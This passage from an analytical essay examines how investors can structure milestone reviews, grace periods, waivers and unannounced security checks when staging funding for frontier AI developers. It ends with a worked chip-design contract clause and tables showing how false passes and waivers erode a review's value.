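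Sales of biotechnology companies look much stricter. The buyer often pays part of the price only if a drug later reaches agreed milestones, an arrangement called an earnout. *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement* (Wallen, 2025) describes a study of 466 sales of life-sciences companies, 242 of which had a milestone due by mid-2025. Of the 609 milestones in that group's 128 biopharmaceutical deals, companies had missed 443 (73 per cent) and achieved 136, and the rest were pending (Fierce Biotech, *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*). Buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due (BioSpace, *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*).

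These figures show that large companies will withhold milestone money, but withholding is easier in an earnout. The buyer already owns the drug, so refusing to pay saves money without ending the work. The buyer may also control the research and so have some influence over whether the milestone is reached. An investor that withholds a tranche can destroy its own investment. Keane recounts in *Hedging a bet or starving startups of cash?* that the Irish payments start-up Plynk had announced a €25 million funding round, but reportedly missed a target, ran short of cash and soon folded. Investors in frontier AI are more like the venture capitalists Guler studied than like drug companies paying an earnout.

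An investor's reluctance to stop funding makes any review less valuable, especially one with a secret cut-off, because the investor can ignore that cut-off unnoticed. When the date is announced, both sides can see that the investor has granted a waiver, and the investor's managers have to explain why.

### Investors that sell chips and cloud services

Investors that supply an AI developer with computing may also profit from selling it, as Peterson notes, but Senkov's investor has no such income. In the $47 million example, if the developer spends all its funding on the investor's cloud service and the investor keeps 3 per cent as profit, the real cost of funding falls to $45.6 million a year. This is just below the level at which Senkov's developer has to offer an interim review. If the investor kept a little over a third of the funding as profit, it would rather keep funding a team that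 had missed its milestone than stop.

The relevant profit is what the investor would lose by stopping. When computing is scarce, a cloud company loses little by stopping because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. If demand is weak and it has built data centres for one customer, it may lose nearly all the income from them. The investor is therefore least likely to stop in a downturn, when the developer is also most likely to miss a commercial target.

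Long contracts add to the pressure. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade. According to the report, Anthropic can't cancel roughly 80 per cent of this or must pay it regardless of use. If a supplier that is also an investor withholds a tranche, its customer may be less able to pay these bills.

The case for any review is therefore weaker when the investor is also a supplier. The announced date still has the advantage that other shareholders can plan for it and ask afterwards what the supplier decided. For the review to have much force, an investor that sells nothing to the developer should decide whether the milestone has been met.

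### Whether stopping ends the project

In Senkov's model, an investor that stops funding a team can't start again. This assumption has little effect on the model's results, because an unfunded team makes no progress and has less time left every day, so the investor wouldn't want to resume funding anyway.

If an investor refuses a tranche, a frontier developer can often find the money elsewhere. Investors put $320 billion into American start-ups in 2025, and ten companies received 30 per cent of it, according to the venture capital association's yearbook (NVCA 2026). If another investor steps in, the project continues, and the first investor may later regret leaving. Devigne and colleagues mention "anti-embarrassment clauses", which protect an investor if a company it gave up on becomes very successful. Such a clause could make it easier for an investor to stop funding a project.

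Whether a developer can find replacement funding matters less for Senkov's result than for the models in which the threat of stopping keeps the developer honest. Senkov's investor still saves its own money by leaving a bad project. But Green and Taylor's secret cut-off keeps a developer honest only if losing the funding would harm it, and a developer with several willing backers would worry much less about probation.

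### Many investors and large payments

The median investment in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample involved four venture capital firms. Usually one negotiated the terms and the others invested on the same terms. Frontier funding rounds also have many investors, some of whom have separate contracts with the developer.

Having several investors strengthens the case for an announced date. Suppose five investors each secretly pick a random review date in the same year. The earliest review will come after two months on average, and if its result leaks, it serves as the review for all five. A shared date gives them the same information on the same day and spares the developer four more rounds of testing. It doesn't remove the pressure to keep investing, since some venture contracts have "pay-to-play" clauses, which reduce the stake or rights of an investor that declines to join a later round.

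Large payments are another reason to announce the review date. The investor in Senkov's model pays continuously and can save money by stopping on any day, but a frontier investor may pay billions of dollars at once. Suppose the last year's $47 million in the example is due at the start of that year. A team that hasn't reached its milestone by then has a 26 per cent chance of finishing in time, so refusing to pay saves the investor about $20.6 million on average. The investor saves nothing if the review takes place the day after the payment and the developer doesn't have to return unspent money.

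When tranches are large, the payment dates largely determine the review dates. If the review date is chosen at random, the result may arrive too late to use, or so early that much may change before the payment. The parties could also randomize the payment date, but that would be very expensive for a developer that has to pay for chips and staff.

### A rival with no known arrival date

Senkov's final date is usually the day a competitor's product is expected. AI companies rarely know that day. If they have no idea when a rival will arrive, an interim review can lose all its value.

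Suppose a rival would make the project worthless if it arrived. It is equally likely to arrive on any day, and takes three years on average. The team finishes stages at the usual rate of one a year, completion pays $100 million and funding costs $40 million a year. The team has a 56 per cent chance of finishing before the rival arrives, and the investor expects to pay for 1.31 years, so it expects to gain $3.75 million. If two years pass without a milestone or a rival, the team's prospects are the same as at the start, and the investor again expects to gain $3.75 million. A missed milestone therefore gives the investor no reason to stop, as in Senkov's model without a deadline.

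In practice, companies can often see a rival getting closer. The risk that the rival wins first then rises with time, and a team that is late becomes a worse investment. Rivals launch their products publicly, so the parties can agree to hold an extra review after a launch. That review would have a clear trigger that the developer doesn't control, unlike a review after a "large jump" in the developer's own abilities. A rival's model may not make the project worthless, since several AI companies can sell similar models. An investor should be wary of any review date that rests on a confident forecast of when a competitor will win.

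### A milestone that moves

Senkov also assumes that both sides know the two stages and how fast the team completes them. Frontier benchmarks can go from very hard to nearly solved within months. If the team's speed differs from what both sides expected at signing, a review date that made sense then could become too easy or too hard to meet. In the example, a review in year 1.95 has a 14 per cent chance of stopping a team that finishes one stage a year, as expected. The chance falls to 2 per cent if the team works twice as fast and rises to 38 per cent if it works half as fast.

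A milestone can also show whether a project is worth continuing. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) studies a project whose quality nobody knows at first. Good projects reach the first milestone faster, and only good ones can be completed, so an early success suggests that the project is good. A long delay makes the project look worse, which gives an investor a reason to review the work even without a known final date.

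But Wolf's developer can gain by delaying the first stage. If it secretly works less then, the investor thinks the project is worse than it is and offers a larger bonus to make the second stage seem worth the effort. The best contract in Wolf's model prevents this by giving larger rewards for early success, mostly through a longer deadline for the second stage. Later successes bring smaller rewards, with more of the money paid immediately. If the investor can hire someone else for the second stage, it replaces a developer that succeeds too late.

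An investor can hardly replace a frontier developer halfway through a project, but it can copy the adjustable deadline. The contract would announce the first review date and a rule for setting the second, such as two more years if the developer reaches a milestone within six months and one more year if it takes longer. For AI work, the parties should also ask why a milestone came early. If every leading company reached it in the same month, the whole field has probably advanced, and the developer may not deserve any credit. A milestone that gets easier as the field advances weakens the case for a distant fixed date, but a series of nearer dates, each with a new test, avoids much of the problem.

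### Developers that can refuse a review

In German venture contracts, bargaining power affects the terms. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) covers 464 investment rounds in 290 companies between 1991 and 2004. Investors used staging in 70 per cent of the cases. Of the staged cases, 59 per cent relied only on negotiating a new deal when the company needed more money, 17 per cent relied only on milestones written into the first contract, and 24 per cent used both.

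Written milestones were more likely when founders could expect to have little bargaining power later. This makes sense because a written milestone protects founders too. If the company meets it, the investor has to pay and can't use the company's need for cash to demand a better price. A founder with other willing investors needs that protection less. Staging as a whole became slightly less common during the boom of 1998 to 2000, when investors had a great deal of money and few companies to put it in. Deals that relied only on milestones rose from 7 per cent of staged cases before 1998 to 24 per cent after 2000.

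The largest AI developers have raised money in conditions more like the boom. SoftBank's 2026 investment in OpenAI, which had no reported milestone, fits Senkov's prediction for a strong developer with an attractive project. It would also fit an investor that didn't want to monitor the company.

Ordinary venture capitalists who give up written milestones often have other protection. In 18 per cent of the financing rounds Kaplan and Stromberg studied, voting control could change hands depending on the company's performance. In 79 per cent, the investor could demand its money back, typically after five years. Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so they have fewer ways to respond to poor results and more reason to attach conditions to their funding.

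A developer with strong bargaining power may refuse every review, but under Senkov's proof it would lose funding if it drew the review date in secret, so an investor with little bargaining power is more likely to get an announced date.

### Paying for a capability and paying for safe conduct

The tranches discussed so far pay for progress, but an investor could also pay a developer for safe conduct, for example $100 million every six months as long as it keeps its security monitoring running and follows its published safety framework. These payments need surprise review dates rather than announced ones, because in inspection models announced checks work better for work that seeks a breakthrough and surprise checks for work that prevents a breakdown. American workplace-safety law likewise generally forbids advance notice of inspections, unless an employer has to make special preparations.

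The investor should keep the two payments separate. If a single $1 billion tranche depends on both a test score and good security, the developer has a strong reason to move staff from security to the model as the test approaches, and the investor may be tempted to excuse a security failure if the score is good. Separate payments also let the investor respond differently to each kind of failure. Stopping funding after a failed capability test may save money, but doing so after a failed security check could leave the developer less able to fix the fault. The investor could instead hold the safety payment in a separate account and release it once an inspector confirms the repair.

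A surprise check also works only if the inspector wants to find problems. An investor about to profit from a launch may not want to find them, so investors shouldn't be able to cancel a visit because the timing is inconvenient.

### When a developer wants to hide a capability

In most models of staged funding, the developer wants to report its milestone. But reaching a milestone can also impose duties or change an agreement with a business partner. If an AI model becomes good enough at hacking, the developer's safety framework may require stronger protection before release. Under Microsoft's 2025 contract with OpenAI, a confirmed declaration of general intelligence would have ended some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare early. If the declaration had instead ended payments to OpenAI, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait.

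*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a related problem, in which an inspector wants a firm to follow the rules and report its own violations. The inspector can verify compliance only through costly visits. A developer that has passed a danger threshold without adding the required protection is in the same position as that firm.

Surprise tests don't necessarily find such a capability sooner. If tests are held every six months on known dates, and a model passes the threshold at an arbitrary moment, the next test is three months away on average. If tests are held at random with the same average frequency, the average wait is six months, because a random schedule can leave long gaps. A developer that can time its model to pass the threshold just after an announced test also has six months until the next one, so random tests at best find the capability as soon, on average,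 as announced tests do.

If the date is announced, the developer could submit an older model, give the new one less computing time or postpone the training run that would take it over the threshold. An inspector who arrives unannounced and can test whatever model the staff are using is much harder to mislead. Unannounced inspections are therefore better for detecting a hidden capability if the developer can choose what to show. If the inspector has full access to every internal model, regular tests are better because they leave shorter gaps.

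The same capability might both release a payment and trigger a safety duty. The developer would then want a high score for its investor and a low one for its safety report, and could get both by using different versions of the model or different amounts of computing time. The contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to use the same result for both purposes. If the payment is $1 billion and the safety work costs $200 million, the developer still gains by revealing the capability.

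### People outside the contract

A review date can suit the investor and the developer while harming people who never agreed to it. Suppose a developer will receive $1 billion if it releases a model by 1 March, and in mid-February its safety team asks for six more weeks. If the contract cancels the payment after a missed date, the extra testing costs the developer $1 billion. If it postpones the payment until testing is finished, the delay costs about $12 million in lost interest, assuming a cost of capital of 10 per cent a year. Anthropic's six-week delay of a model in late 2026 would have been much harder to justify to shareholders under the first contract.

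A contract can reward speed even without a fixed date. In the one-stage example based on Green and Taylor's model, the developer's reward for completion falls by about $830,000 for each month the project takes. This encourages honest work, but the reward falls just as fast while the team looks for dangerous faults. An investor could exclude an agreed period of safety testing when calculating the reward. The developer might then label other work as safety testing, so someone outside the project team would have to approve the excluded time.

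Surprise checks don't fully protect outsiders either, because the investor chooses them to protect its own money. Suppose that cutting back on security saves a developer $50 million a year and adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious incident. If an incident costs the developer $300 million, the developer gains $20 million a year on average by cutting back. If the incident also costs other people $2 billion, society loses $180 million a year on average. An investor that bears none of the $2 billion will pay for too few checks, however well it times them.

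The nursing-home patients in the study by Gandhi and colleagues had no say in the inspection schedule that affected their care. People who might suffer from an AI incident are in a similar position, which is a good reason for governments to keep their own inspection rights instead of relying on investors.

Regular reviews may also influence which projects get money. In a model of venture funding, Parry finds a bias against projects that take a long time to pay off. If investors expect a result within 12 to 18 months, a developer will find it easier to raise money for a model that can improve a test score by then than for slow research into why models misbehave. An investor that wants the slower work could set a later review date or count a careful negative result as meeting the milestone.

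## Writing the review clause: a worked example

Suppose an investor and an AI developer plan to sign a contract on 1 January 2027. The developer will build a system that designs a complete computer chip from a written specification, and the investor will fund the work at $47 billion a year. A finished system would be worth $100 billion to the investor, but only until 1 January 2030, when both sides expect a rival product. The team finishes one stage a year on average, and its milestone is a system that can design the separate parts of a chip. These sums are a thousand times those in the baseline example, but the cost-benefit ratio is still 0.47, so the best review dates stay the same.

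The investor could pay up to $141 billion over three years. With a review after 0.82 years, it would pay $38.6 billion before the review and up to $102.4 billion afterwards. This split is close to the one in Google's deal with Anthropic.

The free model contracts from NVCA (2025) give the parties a starting point, but they still have to settle the substance themselves.

### Seven choices, in order

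| Choice | Reason | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a milestone that an outsider can check | A false result is worthless on any date | Using a word such as "breakthrough" | Two engineers disagree about whether last year's model would have passed |
| Fix the test conditions | The setup alone can move a score across the pass mark | Naming only a benchmark and a score | The contract has no model identifier, computing budget or limit on attempts |
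| Decide who runs the test | Both sides may profit from a particular answer | Letting one side certify the result | The person who signs the certificate gains or loses money by it |
| Set the date | The investor can save only money it has not yet paid | Putting the review after a large payment | The next payment falls due before the result |
| Say what silence means | A developer with bad news gains by waiting | Asking for a report "when available" | Nobody can name the day on which a report would be late |
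| Say what a miss costs | A review that the investor ignores saves nothing | Relying on a penalty that the investor will never use | The developer has already committed the next tranche to suppliers |
| Decide whether to add unannounced checks | A developer can tidy its records before a visit | Announcing the security check | Unread security alerts pile up for months and vanish just before each visit |

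### The milestone and the tester

Even a target with a number and a date can be vague. *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025) gives the example of "$2M ARR by Q2 2026". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, could mean revenue under accounting rules, one quarter's sales scaled up to a year, or cash received.

"A system that can design chip parts" is vaguer still. The drafter could instead require the system to produce working designs for at least 160 of 200 specifications it has not seen, using a standard chip simulator to check whether each design works. The developer can run this test on an internal model, so the contract gives it no reason to rush a release.

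The parties should sign the test rules when they sign the contract. The rules should fix everything that could affect the score, from the model version to how crashes are scored. The tester should wait until shortly before the review to write the tasks, so that they can't leak into the model's training data in the meantime.

Kapen notes that investors often want the right to approve the result, while founders fear meeting the goal and having the investor disagree. The model contracts suggest certification by the company's board or by an outsider. Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* also advises founders to define clearly who decides. A board is a questionable judge of a payment this large, because its members may run the company or represent the investor. An outside laboratory paid a fixed fee is a better choice.

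The laboratory needs protection too. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on its access before the work starts, along with a procedure for requesting more if it finds something unexpected. They also discuss a waiting period before a tester can take a job with the developer or a competitor, and a promise not to sue over good-faith testing, since a tester who fears a lawsuit may soften the report.

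### The date and the grace period

Senkov's formula gives 27 October 2027 (year 0.82) as the investor's best review date, when the review is worth $1.19 billion to the investor. The developer would choose December 2028 (year 1.95), when the review is worth nothing to the investor. A compromise halfway between the two, in May 2028 (year 1.39), is worth $0.84 billion to the investor.

The exact day matters little near the investor's best date. The whole gain is also small compared with the expected spending of $50.7 billion, so other mistakes in the clause can easily cancel it.

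Kapen mentions a 60-day grace period as a founder-friendly term. Adding it to the October date would cost the investor $34 million on average, and adding it to the May 2028 date would cost about $210 million. On the developer's date it would cost about $300 million, and an investor who expected only to break even would refuse to sign. The drafter can avoid this cost by counting the grace period as part of the date. Here, the report is due on 27 September, and a 30-day grace period ends on 27 October.

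The payment schedule has to match the review date. If the investor paid quarterly in advance, its 1 October payment would include more than $8 billion for the weeks after the review. Monthly payments would leave much less at risk, and the October payment should cover only the days up to the 27th.

### When no report arrives

Green and Taylor quote two research funders whose policies treat a missing report differently. The US National Science Foundation reserves the right to withhold future payments if a grant recipient breaks its reporting requirements, so it has to decide whether to withhold them. The ALS Association, a medical charity, makes payments after the first year of a grant only if it has received a satisfactory progress report and records of spending, so a missing report stops the money without anyone having to confront the researcher.

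The charity's approach suits a large AI contract better, though "satisfactory" would need a definition. If no complete result arrives by 27 October, the developer has missed its milestone. The contract should extend the deadline by one day for each day of delay the tester causes. Otherwise, a developer could lose $102.4 billion because a laboratory's computers broke down.

### Waivers and false passes

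So far the investor has always stopped funding a team that lacks its milestone. In practice it may grant a waiver, or the test may wrongly pass the team. Let w be the chance that either happens and the investor then funds the team until it finishes or the three years run out. For these teams, the review might as well not exist. The investor's expected gain is therefore

(1 − w) × V(S) + w × V₀,

where V(S) is the value of a reliable review in year S and V₀ is the value of the project with no interim review, which is −$2.21 billion. The review loses all its worth when w reaches V(S) / (V(S) − V₀). This is about 35 per cent for the review in year 0.82 and 27 per cent for the one in year 1.39.

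| Chance that a team without its milestone keeps its funding | Review in year 0.82 | Review in year 1.39 | Review in year 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.19 billion | $0.84 billion | Zero |
| 10% | $0.85 billion | $0.53 billion | −$0.22 billion |
| 20% | $0.51 billion | $0.23 billion | −$0.44 billion |
| 30% | $0.17 billion | −$0.08 billion | −$0.66 billion |
| 40% | −$0.17 billion | −$0.38 billion | −$0.89 billion |

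Waivers and false passes both raise w. If the test passes 10 per cent of teams that lack the milestone and the investor waives a fifth of the failures the test catches, w is 28 per cent. The review in year 0.82 is then worth only $0.24 billion, and the one in year 1.39 loses money.

Cutting w by about ten percentage points benefits the investor as much as moving the review from year 1.39 to year 0.82. An investor who negotiated a good review date but has a weak test, or doesn't really intend to stop funding, probably focused on the wrong part of the clause.

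If w is the same on every date, the investor's best date doesn't change. But w may well rise with time, as Guler's findings suggest, and this would be another reason to hold the review early.

Short extensions are especially dangerous because each one looks harmless. Extending the October deadline by a month for every team that misses it would cost the investor about $9 million on average. Twelve extensions in a row would cost $970 million, most of the review's value. The contract should therefore allow only one grace period.

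### Good teams that fail

A strict test can make the opposite mistake and stop a team that has reached its milestone. In year 0.82, the investor loses $7.75 billion on average by funding a team without the milestone to the end, but forfeits $47 billion by stopping a team that has it. If the test wrongly failed 7 per cent of the teams that had reached the milestone but not yet finished, the review would be worth nothing, even with no waivers or false passes.

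A longer test reduces both kinds of error. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent, and a system without the milestone solves 70 per cent of chip-design tasks on average, while one that has reached it solves 85 per cent. The figures in the table are calculated as if the result on each task were independent of the others. Real tasks resemble one another, so a real test would need more of them.

| Test in year 0.82 | Teams without the milestone that pass | Teams with it that fail | Investor's expected gain |
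|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks | 8% | 12% | −$1.1 billion |
| 50 tasks, with one retest on new tasks | 15% | 1.4% | $0.4 billion |
| 200 tasks | 0.1% | 2% | $0.8 billion |
| 200 tasks, with one retest on new tasks | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | $1.2 billion |

One retest is clearly worthwhile here, because it saves many good teams while letting a few more weak ones through. Unlimited retests would be a mistake, because a team that hasn't reached the milestone would have a 34 per cent chance of passing the 50-task test at least once in five attempts.

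### Making both sides keep the bargain

The investor's managers find it easier to grant a waiver when nobody will ask about it. Anthropic's published contracts omit the targets, so other shareholders can't tell from them whether a payment followed a success or a waiver. A company may have good reasons to hide its target, but it could still announce whether it met the target, missed it or received a waiver.

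The contract should also require any waiver to come with written reasons from people at the investor who neither negotiated the deal nor sell anything to the developer. Good reasons can be written down in an afternoon, so this requirement still leaves room for a waiver when it is the right decision, for example because the tester made an obvious mistake or a rival dropped out and left the team more time.

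The developer needs protection against an investor who refuses to pay after the developer passes a review. Foley describes an optional penalty in the model contracts that converts the investor's preferred shares into ordinary ones. The investor then loses its right to be paid first if the company is sold or wound up, along with other protections. Kapen warns that if the company has to repeat, before each payment, every promise it made at signing, the investor may find a broken one and walk away. He suggests limiting the repeated promises to fundamental ones, such as those about who owns the shares and the intellectual property.

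Some contracts pay a developer for admitting failure. In this deal the payment would have to be small, because about 44 per cent of teams would collect it. At $2.7 billion, or three weeks' funding, it would use up the investor's entire expected gain. With an independent test, the investor also doesn't need to pay for an honest answer.

### Unannounced checks

The capability test should keep its announced date, but the investor should check spending and security without warning, because the developer can quickly tidy up either one before an announced check. Both the nursing-home records and the Chilean market experiment suggest that people behave better when they can't predict a visit.

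A developer will probably ask for a limit on the number of visits. Suppose the inspector is equally likely to come on any day and makes three visits a year on average. If the contract sets a maximum of three a year, the inspector will make all three visits before the year ends more than half the time, and the developer will then know that nobody will come until January. The drafter would do better to limit the length of each visit, or the average number of visits over the whole contract.

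### The clause in plain words

1. **Milestone.** By 27 September 2027 the developer will show that its system can produce working designs for at least 160 of 200 chip specifications it has not seen.
2. **Test package.** Both sides sign the test rules with this contract, and neither can change them alone. The developer will use the same results in its safety reports.
3. **Tester.** An independent laboratory will write the tasks, run the test for a fixed fee and send the result to both sides on the same day.
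4. **Grace period.** A developer that fails or reports an incomplete test has until 27 October 2027 to finish it or take one retest on new tasks. There is no second extension.
5. **Silence.** If there is no complete result by 27 October, the developer has missed the milestone. Any delay that the laboratory causes moves this date by the same number of days.
6. **Pass.** The investor will continue its monthly payments until the system is complete or the contract ends. If it doesn't pay, it loses the special rights attached to its shares.
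7. **Miss.** The payments end on 27 October.
8. **Waiver.** The investor may continue after a miss only if a committee with no part in the deal or in sales to the developer gives written reasons. The developer will tell its other shareholders about the waiver.
9. **Surprise checks.** An inspector may examine spending, computing records and security on any working day. The investor will keep a separate payment for safe conduct and hold it back until the developer repairs any fault.

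### How firm the ground is

| Part of the clause | Theorem | Field evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced date | Senkov's proof, if reports are truthful and the final date is known | Venture contracts often set time limits, but this doesn't show that the limits work | Whether his assumptions fit the deal |
| Review in October 2027 | The formula gives the date | None | The estimates of cost, payoff and speed |
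| Test package and independent tester | None for these terms | AI scores have changed greatly with the test setup | The choice of tasks, pass mark and laboratory |
| Grace period and retest | None; the figures are calculations from the model | None | The 30 days and the single retest |
| A missing report counts as a miss | Unravelling, if the developer certainly has a result it can prove | None for AI funding | The exception for the laboratory's delays |
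| Written reasons for a waiver | None | Indirect, from investors who kept funding weak companies | The make-up of the committee |
| Surprise checks on spending and security | Ball and Knoepfle's results for preventing breakdowns and for faults that a developer can quickly hide | Nursing homes and fish markets | How often to visit, and whether AI developers would respond in the same way |

The formula's inputs are the least certain numbers in the example. That a chip-design team finishes one stage a year is only an estimate, and the best review date is very sensitive to such estimates. The drafter should recalculate the example with a few different estimates and be suspicious of a deal that makes money under only one of them.

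### When to use a soft cut-off

The clause depends on a milestone that the laboratory can check. If only the developer can tell whether it has made progress, a fixed cut-off gives the developer a reason to falsely claim progress the day before. In that case, it is better to use Green and Taylor's soft deadline, followed by a cut-off date that the investor draws secretly.

It would not rescue this project, though, because the work costs too much for such a contract unless the developer would gain almost nothing by diverting the money. The drafter should look for another milestone or advise the investor not to sign.

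For a much cheaper project, the drafter would replace the test and the October deadline with guaranteed funding up to the soft deadline, followed by a request for a progress report and then probation. The drafter would also add a large reward for completion.

Green and Taylor compare probation with the way project managers treat "slippage", the amount of time a project is behind schedule. Sponsors usually extend the whole schedule instead of taking the lost weeks out of later stages, but they become more likely to cancel as the delay grows. Extending the schedule works only if there is time left. Their model has no final date, so a soft cut-off is a poor fit for a project that becomes worthless when a rival arrives on a known day.

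The clause must also bind the investor to stop paying when the secret date comes, so a third party should draw the date, keep it sealed and control the account that pays the developer. If the investor won't give up that control, an announced cut-off with a strict waiver rule is safer, because both sides will at least know when the investor has broken it.
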